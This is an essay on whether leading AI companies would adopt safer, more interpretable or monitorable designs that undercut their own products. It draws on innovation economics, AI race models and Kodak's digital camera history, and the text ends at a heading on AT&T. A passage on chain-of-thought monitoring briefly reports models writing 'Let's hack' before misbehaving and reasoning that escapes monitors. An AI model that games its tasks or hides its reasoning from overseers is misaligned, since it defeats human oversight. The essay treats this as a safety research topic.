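# Would successful AI companies adopt safer designs that undercut their own products?

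## What a safer design is and how it can cost its maker sales

Companies have sometimes delayed or shelved an invention because it threatened a product they relied on for income. Leading AI companies may have a similar reason to neglect safer versions of their own systems. Some AI models that are easier to understand or control are also less capable, more expensive to run or less pleasant to use than the ones on sale, and a customer who switched to a safer model might stop paying for the existing one.

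OpenAI's products, for example the chatbot ChatGPT, run on neural networks, which are trained rather than programmed line by line. In training, a network adjusts billions of internal connections, called weights, until it does its task well. OpenAI wrote in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that the result is "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

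In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at the company tried to build a network that was easier to understand from the start. They trained small language models on computer code and forced most of the weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They then picked 20 very simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text, and removed every part of the model that a task did not need. The circuit that remained for the quotation marks had 12 small components and 9 connections. Some of the components detect that a quotation mark has opened and whether it is single or double, and a later layer copies the type. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those the team found in ordinary models of similar skill. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers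 Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many single weights can be explained on their own, which is not true of ordinary models.

At a fixed size, setting more of a model's weights to zero makes it easier to interpret but less capable, although larger sparse models improved on both counts. Gao and colleagues called their models very inefficient to train and run, and "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities", meaning those of the best models of the day. In a forum post, also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the team said its main hope was a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

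If the team succeeds, OpenAI would have a powerful model that brings in its revenue and that nobody fully understands, and a weaker one that engineers could inspect part by part. Some hospitals or banks might well prefer the weaker one. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to sell it to them, even though it could take sales from the powerful model.

### The terms

A safer design is an AI model or product built to be easier to understand, monitor, restrict or correct than the one its maker now sells, though it can still be dangerous. An incumbent is a firm that already earns well from an established product. When an incumbent's new product takes buyers away from its old one, economists call the lost sales cannibalization. A newcomer has no established product, so it has no sales to lose this way.

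The safety tax is the capability, speed, money or sales that a company gives up by choosing the safer design. Many researchers call it the "alignment tax", and LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* treats the two terms as synonyms. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided it into worse performance, the expense of development, and the delay before release. He proposed measuring worse performance by the extra computing the safer model needs to match the less safe one. If the safer model has to try every task twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%.

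The safety tax can also be negative. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further, with human feedback, to follow instructions. Leike reported that people on average preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. When safety work makes a product more useful, a company has a commercial reason to do it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of safety methods that act early in training, says that developers are more likely to adopt a technique when its safety tax is low.

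Interpretability is how well people can work out what happens inside a model and why it produces its outputs. The sparse models are designed specifically for this. Another approach, which takes fewer resources, is to read the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. Monitorability is how well an overseer can predict a model's relevant behaviour from observable evidence, such as this written reasoning.

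*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's written reasoning is informative. Almost all leading models are transformers, in which information passes upward through a fixed number of layers for each word produced. A long series of dependent steps does not fit into one pass, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. On hard tasks, some of the real reasoning therefore has to appear in the text, and models trained on human language tend to write it in a form that people can follow. Some models have written things like "Let's hack" before misbehaving. However, the incriminating part of the reasoning is not guaranteed to appear.

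### Kinds of safer design

Five kinds of design matter for the question.

- Some models are interpretable by construction, like OpenAI's sparse ones. Their makers accept a limit on the network's form so that people can trace what it computes.
- Other models keep their reasoning in readable text. The alternative is an architecture that lets a model do more of its thinking internally, for example recurrent depth, in which the model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes anything.
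- A system can answer questions without acting. It may recommend a change to a company's software, but it cannot log in and make the change.
- A system can do one narrow job, such as translating documents or predicting the shapes of proteins, and lack the general abilities that would let it do much else.
- A general product can carry restrictions that some users dislike: refusals, identity checks, limits on what it may touch without a person's approval.

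How much a safer design protects people varies, and it can change as models improve. Readable reasoning protects people only as long as models need to write their reasoning down, and recent models can do more without writing it down. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) acknowledges that this already casts doubt on the method. In its experiments, though, training a model specifically to keep its reasoning informative improved monitorability. It is not yet known how well this improvement survives further training.

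### Why a firm might hold one back

Of the motives for holding back a safer design, cannibalization is the closest to the old stories of shelved inventions. Suppose a company makes $30 a month in profit on each user of its main model and would make $20 on each user of a safer one. If 100 users switch, the company loses $1,000 a month and needs 50 new users to make up the loss. A newcomer with the same safer model would gain $20 a month from each of those 100 users. Economists have modeled this difference formally.

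Business stealing, in which one firm takes sales from another, gives a company a different reason to avoid a safer design. If the safer product is less capable than what rivals offer, customers may leave the company altogether. Leike thought even a 10% loss of performance might be too much in a competitive market, because business customers who reach a model through a programming interface can easily switch suppliers. His example was DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with cautious restrictions. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and spread more widely. He added that this was only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

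Staff at AI companies mostly cite competition from rivals when they explain why they do not slow down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, from September 2026, describes executives and researchers who believe they cannot safely slow the race alone and want governments or other outsiders to restrain everyone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, was unconvinced and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. His objection has some force, because a company that keeps racing only because of its rivals should welcome a rule that binds them too. But a company can oppose a bill because it is badly drafted or covers only some competitors, so the lobbying alone does not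 establish OpenAI's motive.

Launching a safer product can also suggest that the older one was unsafe, and people harmed by the older one may use that in court. In *Pure Smoke*, a history of the search for a safer cigarette, the law professor Givelber (2005) gives the example of a guest who falls down a dark staircase, after which the owner installs a light. If the guest can present the new light as proof of fault, owners may prefer to leave their stairs dark. A researcher at the tobacco company Liggett testified that his superiors had a similar worry about a safer cigarette. They felt that selling it "would seriously indict them for having sold other types of cigarettes", as quoted in SourceWatch's *James D. Mold*.

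American law tries to remove the fear that a safer design will be used in court against the old one. Under Rule 407, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a plaintiff cannot use later safety measures to prove negligence or a product defect. The drafters wanted to avoid discouraging "steps in furtherance of added safety", according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 407 Commentary*. But courts may admit the same evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible, and Givelber called the rule "riddled with exceptions". Still, he found little direct evidence that liability makes firms behave less safely. A mass producer that knows of a danger and does nothing faces claims from every future buyer, and these usually outweigh the claims of past buyers.

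For AI companies, the fear that a safer design would be an admission of danger is probably the weakest of these motives. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, wrote of "existential risks to society" in its prospectus for investors, so releasing a safer model would hardly be its first acknowledgment of danger. But a general warning about the technology is very different from an admission that a particular product was defective, and lawyers may care a good deal about the difference.

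The motive matters because a remedy for one can make another worse. Newcomers, which have no old product to protect, help against cannibalization, as does a large buyer that promises to pay for the safer version. But newcomers also add competition, which makes business stealing worse. The remedy for business stealing is a standard that every competitor has to meet. These measures do little for a firm whose lawyers fear that a safer design would look like an admission that the old one was unsafe. That firm needs better protection in court, or a legal duty to make the change, so that the change no longer looks like an admission.

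### What counts as suppression

Stories about companies burying inventions are popular and often wrong, so the accusation needs a test. A company has buried a safer design only if it had a workable one, knew that it did, and held it back to protect an existing product, not because the design was poor, premature or costly.

OpenAI's sparse models don't qualify as safer designs that could cost their maker sales, because they are research models that handle simple coding tasks and are far from anything a customer would buy. OpenAI also made the work public by publishing the method and releasing the weights.

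The motive is the hardest part to establish. Nearly every safer design carries some safety tax, so a company can nearly always say that it declined because of cost, and often that will be true. Leike noted that a high tax puts off even a firm with no competitors, since customers pay less for a weaker product and every month of delay loses revenue. One test is whether a newcomer would have launched the same design at the same cost. If so, the incumbent was probably protecting its old product. A firm that holds back only because rivals would beat the safer product does not meet this test, because the obstacle is that buyers want something else. A firm that fears a launch would be seen as admitting the old product was unsafe can meet it, since it is shielding that product from lawsuits.

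Internal documents written before any dispute are the best evidence of a company's motives. Some from older industries have become public, often through lawsuits, but very few from AI companies have.

The test also misses a firm that never pays to finish a safer design, because it detects only finished designs that were shelved. Interpretable models could stay small for years simply because the money goes to the models that sell.

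### The leading companies in late 2026

The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the strongest publicly available models. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on AI for their income, which comes from subscriptions and from fees that businesses pay based on use.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times its revenue in the same period a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). It made an operating loss of $693 million over those six months, but it generated cash and reported an adjusted profit that excludes pay in shares. In November it raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*).

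OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about $17 billion for Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The two companies have counted revenue differently, so the gap is approximate. Businesses now supply more than half of OpenAI's revenue, according to Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026). OpenAI is still far from profitable, Dina (2026) noted in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. At the end of November, its sales were running at about $50 billion a year, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

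Google is an older incumbent. Capital Brief's *Alphabet shares surge as Google Cloud delivers record revenue growth* puts revenue at its parent, Alphabet, at $109.9 billion in one quarter reported earlier in the year, including $60.4 billion from search and $20 billion from cloud computing. In the second quarter, search grew 17% and cloud 82% from a year earlier, Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Google could absorb a weak year for its AI models far more easily than the other two.

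Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, are a newer source of revenue for AI companies. OpenAI recovered ground in 2026 partly by concentrating on them. According to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), Anthropic told investors that it wants to move beyond answering questions and writing code, toward millions of autonomous collaborators that work on assignments lasting weeks. A system that answers questions but does not act would compete with the agents that plan depends on.

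Restrictions also cost money. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, so stricter checks on new customers would have reduced sales. All three companies also face competition. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it for users. Its five largest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue, and OpenAI has been cutting prices aggressively.

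## What economic theory predicts about firms that would undercut themselves

Whether a company gains by launching a product that competes with its own depends on what would happen if it didn't. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied a monopolist that no rival could challenge, even with a new invention. He concluded that such a firm has less incentive to innovate than a firm in a competitive market, because an invention would partly replace profits the monopolist already earns. When later economists included rivals in the analysis, several reached the opposite conclusion.

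In a simple example that covers the main cases, an incumbent earns $100 million from its established AI model. A safer design would earn $60 million, but $45 million of that would come from people who now buy the old model, which would then earn $45 million less. Developing the design costs $10 million, and launching it costs another $20 million. For simplicity, prices don't depend on which firm is selling.

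A newcomer would earn 60, spend 30 and keep 30, so it would build the safer design. The incumbent's profit depends on its own choice and on whether the newcomer enters the market.

| What happens | Sum | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds the safer design | 100 | 100 |
| The incumbent develops it and shelves it, and the newcomer stays out | 100 − 10 | 90 |
| The incumbent launches it, and the newcomer stays out | 100 − 45 + 60 − 10 − 20 | 85 |
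| The newcomer launches it | 100 − 45 | 55 |

### A monopolist with nothing to fear

An incumbent that faces no newcomer would not develop the safer design, because doing so would leave it with 85 instead of 100. The design would cost 30 and bring in 60, but 45 of that would replace money the incumbent already earns from its own buyers, so only 15 would be new. This is Arrow's replacement effect. The incumbent would go ahead only if less than 30 of the 60 came from its own buyers. Otherwise it would never pay to develop the design, so there would be no shelved version in its files.

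Arrow's own proof was about cheaper ways of making an existing product. Some inventions cut costs so far that the old method can no longer compete. Any owner of such an invention would earn the same profit from it, but a monopolist gains less because it was already earning a profit. With smaller savings, Arrow argued, the monopolist gains less because it sells less to keep its price up, perhaps 60 units where a competitive industry would sell 100. Saving a dollar a unit is then worth about $60 to the monopolist and about $100 to an inventor who can license the method to the whole competitive industry.

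Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, surveyed this research and listed the assumptions behind Arrow's result: a single successful inventor holds perfect and permanent rights, the monopolist faces no competition in either the old technology or the new one, and competitive firms earn nothing from the old one. Gilbert also warned that the conclusion does not apply directly to new products, because a firm can keep selling the old product alongside the new one and profit from both.

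### Getting there before a rival

Gilbert had himself challenged Arrow in a 1982 paper with David Newbery. In their model, a newcomer can also pursue the invention, and whichever firm spends more gets the patent. An incumbent that does nothing lets the newcomer in and ends up with 55 instead of keeping its 100.

If developing the safer design first gives the incumbent a patent that blocks the newcomer, the incumbent does best by shelving the design, which leaves it with 90, compared with 85 from launching. Once it has spent 10 on development, launching would cost another 20 and bring in only 15. If launching cost less than 15, the incumbent would block the newcomer and also sell the safer design. Economists use the term "sleeping patent" for a patent that a firm holds but does not use, and Norbäck et al. (2020) credit Gilbert and Newbery with showing why a firm might want one.

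The incumbent can also outbid the newcomer for the patent. On top of the development cost, it could pay up to 35 and be no worse off than if the newcomer entered the market, while the newcomer could pay at most 30. The example ignores that competition usually also pushes prices down, which gives the incumbent even more to protect.

But shelving a design may not stop others from launching it, because they can work it out for themselves. Launching first might still keep the newcomer out. If the two firms had to share the 60 and the newcomer expected less than half, it could not recover its costs of 30. The incumbent would then launch, because 85 is better than 55. The threat of a newcomer can therefore lead the incumbent to shelve a safer design or to launch it, depending on whether the incumbent controls the only way to develop it.

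In his survey, Gilbert acknowledges that the 1982 result depends on strong assumptions. The firm that spends more must be nearly certain to win, the patent must be the only way into the market, the incumbent must have no competitors in the old product, and the two firms must be unable to make a deal. Salant (1982), in his *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, challenged a version of the last assumption, arguing that if firms can sell their patents, newcomers that are better at research always win the race.

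Even if a newcomer develops the safer design first, the design may never reach the market. In the example, the newcomer can make 40 by launching it, and the incumbent would then lose 45. The incumbent could offer 42 for the rights and never release the design, and both firms would be better off than if it had launched. Competition authorities might forbid the deal.

No leading AI company seems to control the only way to build a safer design. OpenAI's method for building sparse models is public, and any developer can decide to keep a model's reasoning readable. A company would therefore have little reason to shelve either design to keep others from using it, though it might have reason to buy a newcomer that had a good design.

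### When nobody knows who will succeed

The firm that spends the most on research is rarely certain to make the discovery first. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, replied to Gilbert and Newbery with a model in which spending more only improves a firm's chances. The incumbent keeps earning its old profits until someone makes the discovery, so it has less reason to hurry. In the model, it invests less than the challenger and wins the patent less than half the time.

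The example illustrates her point. If the newcomer has a 20% chance of success, an incumbent that does nothing can expect 91, which is 100 minus 20% of the 45 it would lose if the newcomer succeeded. That is more than it would get from launching (85) or shelving (90). The incumbent prefers launching to doing nothing only if it thinks the newcomer's chance of success is above one in three.

Gilbert noted that Reinganum's result holds when the invention makes the old technology irrelevant, and for some but not all smaller advances. When the old product remains a close substitute for the new one, the incumbent can again pre-empt the newcomer. He found it easy to construct plausible cases in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the newcomer's rate.

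If the old product will become obsolete anyway, the replacement effect disappears. *The Arrow Effect under Competitive R&D* (Cozzi 2007) makes this argument for industries where many firms are researching and one company's effort does not change how soon its product becomes obsolete. In the example, the incumbent then loses the 45 whatever it does, so it only has to ask whether its share of the 60 would cover the 30 it must spend, as a newcomer would. Mitsuru Igami later tested several of these forces against each other using data on hard disk drive makers.

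For AI, the answer probably depends on the safer design. A company that shares the OpenAI team's doubts about sparse models has little reason to fear that a newcomer will soon sell a competitive one, so it can wait. A system that answers questions without acting is much easier to build, so there is less uncertainty about whether a newcomer could make one than about how many people would buy it.

### A safer product that is also weaker

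So far we have assumed that prices are fixed. But a firm that sells both the old and the new product can set the two prices together, which a newcomer cannot do. If it raises the price of the old product, for instance, many of the buyers who leave will switch to its new one. Chen and Schwartz (2010), in *Product Innovation Incentives*, weighed this advantage against the sales that the new product takes from the old.

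In the model, buyers are spread evenly along a line, with the old product at one end and the new one at the other. A buyer's position represents their taste, and the further a product is from them, the less they will pay for it. One product can also be of higher quality, meaning that a buyer halfway between the two would pay more for it. Each person buys one unit, and only the innovator can sell the new product.

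Suppose a product at the far end of the line is worth $12 less to a buyer than one at the near end. A monopolist with only the old product has to price it low enough that the most distant buyer will still buy it. If it adds an equally good product at the other end, no buyer is more than halfway from a product, and it can charge everyone $6 more. A newcomer selling that product against the old one would make $12 a sale but win only half the buyers, which averages $6 per buyer in the market, so the two firms have the same incentive to introduce a product of equal quality.

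The tie breaks when quality differs. Chen and Schwartz's formulas give these gains per buyer in the market, before the fixed costs of development and launch:

| New product compared with the old one | Secure monopolist's gain | Newcomer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Worth $6 more | $9.38 | $8.17 |
| Equal | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Worth $6 less | $3.38 | $4.17 |

In their model, a secure monopolist has more incentive than a newcomer to add a product only if the new product is higher quality. If the new product were worth between $24 and $36 less than the old one, a newcomer could still sell it at a profit, but the monopolist would not sell it even if launching it were free.

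A safer but weaker AI model falls on the wrong side of this line. The economic model ranks products by quality minus the cost of producing each unit, so a safer AI model that is just as capable but more expensive to run is also a weaker product. OpenAI's sparse models are both less capable and more expensive to run.

Newcomers gain less when the old product is already cheap. If several firms sell it at cost, the newcomer whose product is worth $6 less gains only 38 cents per buyer, less than a tenth of what it would gain against a monopolist. A price war over ordinary AI models leaves companies with less existing profit to protect, but also with very little to earn from a safer and weaker alternative.

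The rule about quality has exceptions. Moresi and Schwartz (2023), in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*, studied new products that are worse but cheaper to make, like the budget phones that companies sell beside their best ones. If everyone in the market already buys something, the monopolist can have the strongest incentive to add the cheap version. It can raise the price of the good version, and buyers who give that version up will buy its cheap one instead. In their examples where some people buy nothing, the newcomer had more to gain than the monopolist. A narrow AI system that only translates documents might be cheap enough to run for this exception to apply.

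In these models, safety counts as quality only to the extent that buyers will pay for it. A bank may well pay extra for an agent that asks for approval before it moves money. But identity checks and refusals often protect someone other than the customer, who experiences them as a defect. Economists would expect an incumbent to willingly adopt safety features that its customers will pay for and to resist those that annoy them.

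### The cost of changing over

Introducing a new technology can also disrupt a firm's business. *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions* (Holmes, Levine and Schmitz, 2008) gives examples. General Motors filled factories with robots in the 1980s, and some of the robots smashed cars and dismembered each other. Many of those plants ran far below capacity for months. When Japanese steelmakers changed to a better furnace in the 1950s and 1960s, their productivity fell by an estimated 14% at first and took about three years to get back near the old level.

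A firm loses more money from such a disruption when each sale is very profitable. If two firms each lose 1,000 sales while switching, the one that makes $30 per sale loses $30,000, and the one that makes $3 loses $3,000. Market power raises the profit on each sale, so it makes firms more reluctant to switch. When Holmes and colleagues added disruptions to Gilbert and Newbery's model, a big enough disruption reversed the result, and the rival was willing to pay more for the new technology than the incumbent was.

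This gives a profitable AI company another reason to stay with a design that works. Its engineers have built their training and serving systems around the current kind of model, and business customers have built their own software on top of it. Switching to a differently built model could break both the company's systems and its customers' software. But this argument is strongest when a company replaces its main product, and much weaker when it sells the safer model alongside the old one and lets customers move when they like. AI companies also have experience with switching models, because they replace them often.

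### Races between AI companies

The theories above are mostly about whether to sell a particular invention, while models of AI races are about how much care firms take when each wants to be ahead. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. A catastrophe would hurt every firm, whichever firm caused it.

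When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share of its own resources to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous. Above a certain number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the firms, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains, in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a company cannot escape a catastrophe by dropping out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but the effect on danger depends on the number of firms. With only a few, extra resources can leave more room for safety.

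A company in this model can sometimes gain by slowing down if it can credibly commit to doing so. Its rivals then have less reason to hurry, so they slow down too, which lowers the risk for everyone, including the company that slowed first. A slowdown that rivals cannot see, or that the company could drop next month, would not have this effect. As Bueno de Mesquita pointed out, the same logic gives companies a selfish reason to want rules that bind all of them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a related model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make a shared slower pace harder to sustain.

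*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models developers that each choose how tightly to restrain their technology. Looser restraint makes a product stronger and increases its market share, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe. That risk depends only on the least careful developer, so a company that is more careful than its rivals loses customers without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, every developer therefore chooses the same level of restraint.

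How much a careful company loses depends on how strongly buyers favour the best product. If two equally strong firms divide the market in proportion to the strength of their products, and one makes its product 10% weaker, it still keeps 47% of the market. If buyers respond much more sharply to the difference (an exponent of 10 in Polborn's formula), it keeps 26%. Jan Leike's worry that a 10% loss of performance might be too much applies to the second kind of market.

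In Polborn's model, a single developer would be more careful than two, but firms can be most reckless when there are two and become less so as more rivals enter, because a slightly stronger product is then less likely to decide who wins. The 2026 model reaches a different result because it divides a fixed pool of resources among firms that all want to be first. Theory therefore gives fairly good reason to think that rivalry weakens safety, but it is a much poorer guide to whether five companies are more dangerous than three.

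### Market power or rivalry

Cannibalization and business stealing can both keep a safer design off the market, but competition reduces the first problem and worsens the second. Cannibalization matters when a company has profits that would be secure if it did nothing. In the worked example, the incumbent ignored the safer design when it had no challenger, but the threat of a newcomer could push it to launch. Business stealing matters when customers can switch to a rival. If a monopolist adds unpopular restrictions to its only model, it loses just the few customers who would rather have no AI than a restricted one, and with them perhaps 10 of its 100 in profit. If a rival offered an unrestricted model, it might lose 50.

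No leading AI company in late 2026 resembles Arrow's secure monopolist. Several strong suppliers compete for customers who can leave, so business stealing describes the market better. Shapiro (2012) argued in *Competition and Innovation* that firms innovate when they can win or protect profitable sales by offering customers more. AI companies can win or lose sales this way, which gives them a strong incentive to offer whatever customers value, but this competition gives them no incentive to adopt a safer design that customers value less.

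Cannibalization could still matter in parts of the market. A customer that has handed months of work to one company's agents may find it hard to leave, which gives the company some secure profit to protect from its own safer products. Mergers, or the failure of a leading company, would give the survivors more such profit. Cannibalization and business stealing also affect different decisions. A company can add a safer model to its range without making its main model less attractive to buyers, although the work takes engineers and computing power. It is more likely to lose customers to rivals when it restricts the main model or builds the next one on a safer but weaker design.

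Whether or not companies face competition, the market does not get buyers to pay for preventing harm to other people. If an AI agent helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the hospital bears the damage, even though it may never have been a customer of the company that made the agent. Suppose a safer design would spare outsiders 50 in damage but would earn only 25 in sales and cost 30 to develop and launch. An incumbent would turn it down because it would lose money, and so would a newcomer with no existing product to protect.

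## Film and telephones: what the company archives show

People who accuse companies of burying inventions usually cite Kodak and the American telephone monopoly AT&T. In the popular versions, Kodak invented the digital camera and hid it to keep selling film, and AT&T invented an answering machine and suppressed it for half a century. Neither invention concerned safety, and the people who stood to benefit were paying customers, so the two stories only help show how companies protect old products. Historians have studied internal papers from both firms, so we can compare the stories with what managers wrote at the time.

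### The camera of 1975

Steve Sasson, an electrical engineer at Kodak, got the first portable digital camera working in December 1975. In *We Had No Idea*, he called it "a rather odd-looking collection of digital circuits". It was about the size of a toaster, its lens came from a bin of used parts, and it stored pictures on a cassette tape for viewing on a television.

The pictures from Sasson's digital camera were black and white and had 10,000 pixels. Managers kept asking him when ordinary people might want a camera like this. As he recalled in PetaPixel's *How Steve Sasson Invented the Digital Camera*, he asked Kodak's research labs how many pixels would match the worst film format then on sale, and they told him two million for color. That is 200 times what he had, or between seven and eight doublings. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, the camera would need about 15 years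 to reach that level, and Sasson told his managers it would take 15 to 20.

The patent for this camera is public. Sasson and his manager applied for it in May 1977 and received it in December 1978 (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025, *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise*), so the claim that Kodak hid the camera is wrong. Snopes also calls that story an oversimplification, partly because the product was not ready.

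Managers did dislike the idea, which Sasson had presented as "Film-less Photography" to people whose business depended on film. But they also had ordinary objections: the pictures were poor, the camera would be expensive, and few customers wanted to look at snapshots on a television. The 1975 camera therefore fails the first step of the test for suppression, because Kodak did not yet have a workable product to hold back.

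### The refusals of 1989 and 1992

Kodak's later work is stronger evidence that it held back digital cameras to protect film. In 1989 Sasson and a colleague, Robert Hills, built a digital camera that resembled modern professional ones, with memory cards and image compression. Sasson told The New York Times that the marketing department could have sold it but would not, for fear of losing film sales. Business Insider's *This man invented the digital camera in 1975* relays the interview, including his complaint that the camera "never saw the light of day".

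That was true of the model he and Hills had built, but two years later Kodak began selling a different professional digital camera, the DCS. It combined Kodak's electronics with the body of a Nikon film camera and cost at least $20,000. Kodak had sold 974 by 1994. If fear of losing film sales delayed Kodak's professional cameras, the delay lasted about two years, in a market with very few buyers.

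The strongest accusation against Kodak comes from Don Strickland, a former vice-president. He said Kodak had developed the world's first consumer digital camera, but his team could not get approval to sell it "because of fear of the effects on the film market". Usborne (2012) printed the statement in *The moment it all went wrong for Kodak*, the day after the company filed for bankruptcy. A version on the blog EOSHD dates the missed launch to 1992 and uses the word "cannibalisation".

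Digital Camera World's *Kodak is by no means the brand it used to be* summarizes a fuller account that Strickland later gave to a BBC podcast. He had hidden the camera's development in Japan because he thought colleagues at headquarters in Rochester, New York, would stop it. In 1992 about 20 top executives found out and called him to a meeting that went badly. He left for Apple the next year and persuaded Kodak to sell him the rights. Apple launched the camera in 1994 as the QuickTake 100, and Kodak built it.

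Sasson's account supports Strickland's. He told WTOP in *Inventor of 1st digital camera* (2023) that Kodak made the QuickTake without claiming it as its own because "we were still afraid of cannibalizing film". Both men were speaking from memory decades later, and Strickland was discussing his own rejected project, but they had both worked at Kodak at the time and gave the same motive.

Apple had no film business to protect, and it launched the QuickTake, the camera that Kodak's executives had turned down. This suggests that Kodak was protecting film. But the QuickTake cost $749 and sold only 40,000 units, and Apple dropped it within a few years, so an executive who said in 1992 that consumers were not ready would have been right.

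The 1992 refusal probably passes the test. Kodak's executives knew they had a camera good enough to sell, and they refused at least partly out of concern for film. The harm to consumers was small, because they could buy the camera under Apple's name two years later.

### What Kodak's papers add

The Kodak legend also makes the broader claim that the company neglected digital photography until it was too late. Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022) tested this claim against half a century of evidence in an earlier draft of their history, *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*. They read annual reports, executives' speeches, technical reports and the employee newspaper, and interviewed 27 people involved in the decisions, including Sasson and Strickland.

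In 1978, Kodak's forecasters expected digital photography to replace film in the 2000s, and digital camera sales did catch up with film camera sales in 2002. From the early 1980s, Kodak spent a third of its research budget on digital technology. It released dozens of digital products, set up separate units to sell them and hired two chief executives from technology companies. It lost $440 million on its digital projects in 1997 alone but continued them, and it was the leading seller of digital cameras in the United States in 2004 and 2005.

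Vinokurova and Kapoor find only limited evidence of inertia, the usual explanation for Kodak's failure. Their evidence rules out the claim that Kodak neglected new technologies, but it is weaker against the claim that Kodak shelved them, because a company can pay for research and still refuse to sell the result. They report that in the 1950s the founding director of Kodak's laboratories told staff working on photocopiers that he found the work interesting but hated to see them doing it, since it would help others to displace film. Managers had similar misgivings about digital research in the 1970s but funded it anyway.

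Several of Kodak's digital products were also designed to keep people buying film. The Photo CD, launched in 1992, put scans of a customer's negatives on a disc. Cineon, from the same year, let film studios scan their footage, edit it on a computer and print it back onto film. Vinokurova and Kapoor say that Cineon prolonged Kodak's movie film business, which mattered because movies took up 10% to 15% of the film the company made and helped pay for its factories.

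In their account, the comparison with film hurt the digital projects most. Film was so profitable that copiers, medicines and digital cameras all looked like failures beside it. Kodak's managers expected digital photography to earn, at worst, the thin margins of consumer electronics, so they also looked for more profitable businesses. In 1988 Kodak bought the drug company Sterling for $5.1 billion, but that disappointed them too. Film sales kept growing through most of the 1990s, so there was little in the accounts to suggest that film was a poor standard.

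This differs from the replacement effect. Suppose Kodak earns $60 on every $100 of film sales and $5 on every $100 of digital camera sales. A manager who compares the two will turn digital down. But if Sony is going to sell digital cameras whatever Kodak does, Kodak will lose the $60 anyway, and its choice is between $5 and nothing. A company that keeps judging new products by its old margin can reject one that would leave it better off. An AI company could make the same mistake by asking whether a safer model would earn as much as its main one.

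In *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (Shih, 2016), Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital division from 1997 to 2003, calls the criticism that Kodak compromised its digital work to protect film "overblown". His division had no film business to defend, he writes, and it built a leading position in digital cameras, but digital cameras were a bad business. Color film needs as many as 24 chemical layers laid down in the dark at 300 feet a minute, and only two competitors, Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert, had the skill and scale to challenge Kodak seriously. But a good engineer could buy the parts of a digital camera and put one together, so hundreds of companies did. Phones with cameras then destroyed most of the market.

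Shih was defending his own record, and he arrived five years after Strickland's meeting, so he did not witness it. Other observers of his period disagree with him. Kamal Munir, a professor of strategy at Cambridge, talked to Kodak's senior managers in the late 1990s and early 2000s. He told the BBC podcast that some of them "were still in denial" and that the company was trying to avoid cannibalizing film. But Shih's argument about profits is consistent with the company's results. Kodak's consumer digital cameras became profitable only in the second half of 2003, and even with the largest share of the American market, the company earned too little from them to replace its earnings from film.

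A modest version of the suppression story is still plausible. Fear of losing film sales probably kept Kodak from selling a consumer digital camera under its own name in the early 1990s. That fear is much less likely to have caused Kodak's 2012 bankruptcy, because the company later won the market share that an earlier start might have brought and still could not make enough money.

### The telephone company's answering machine

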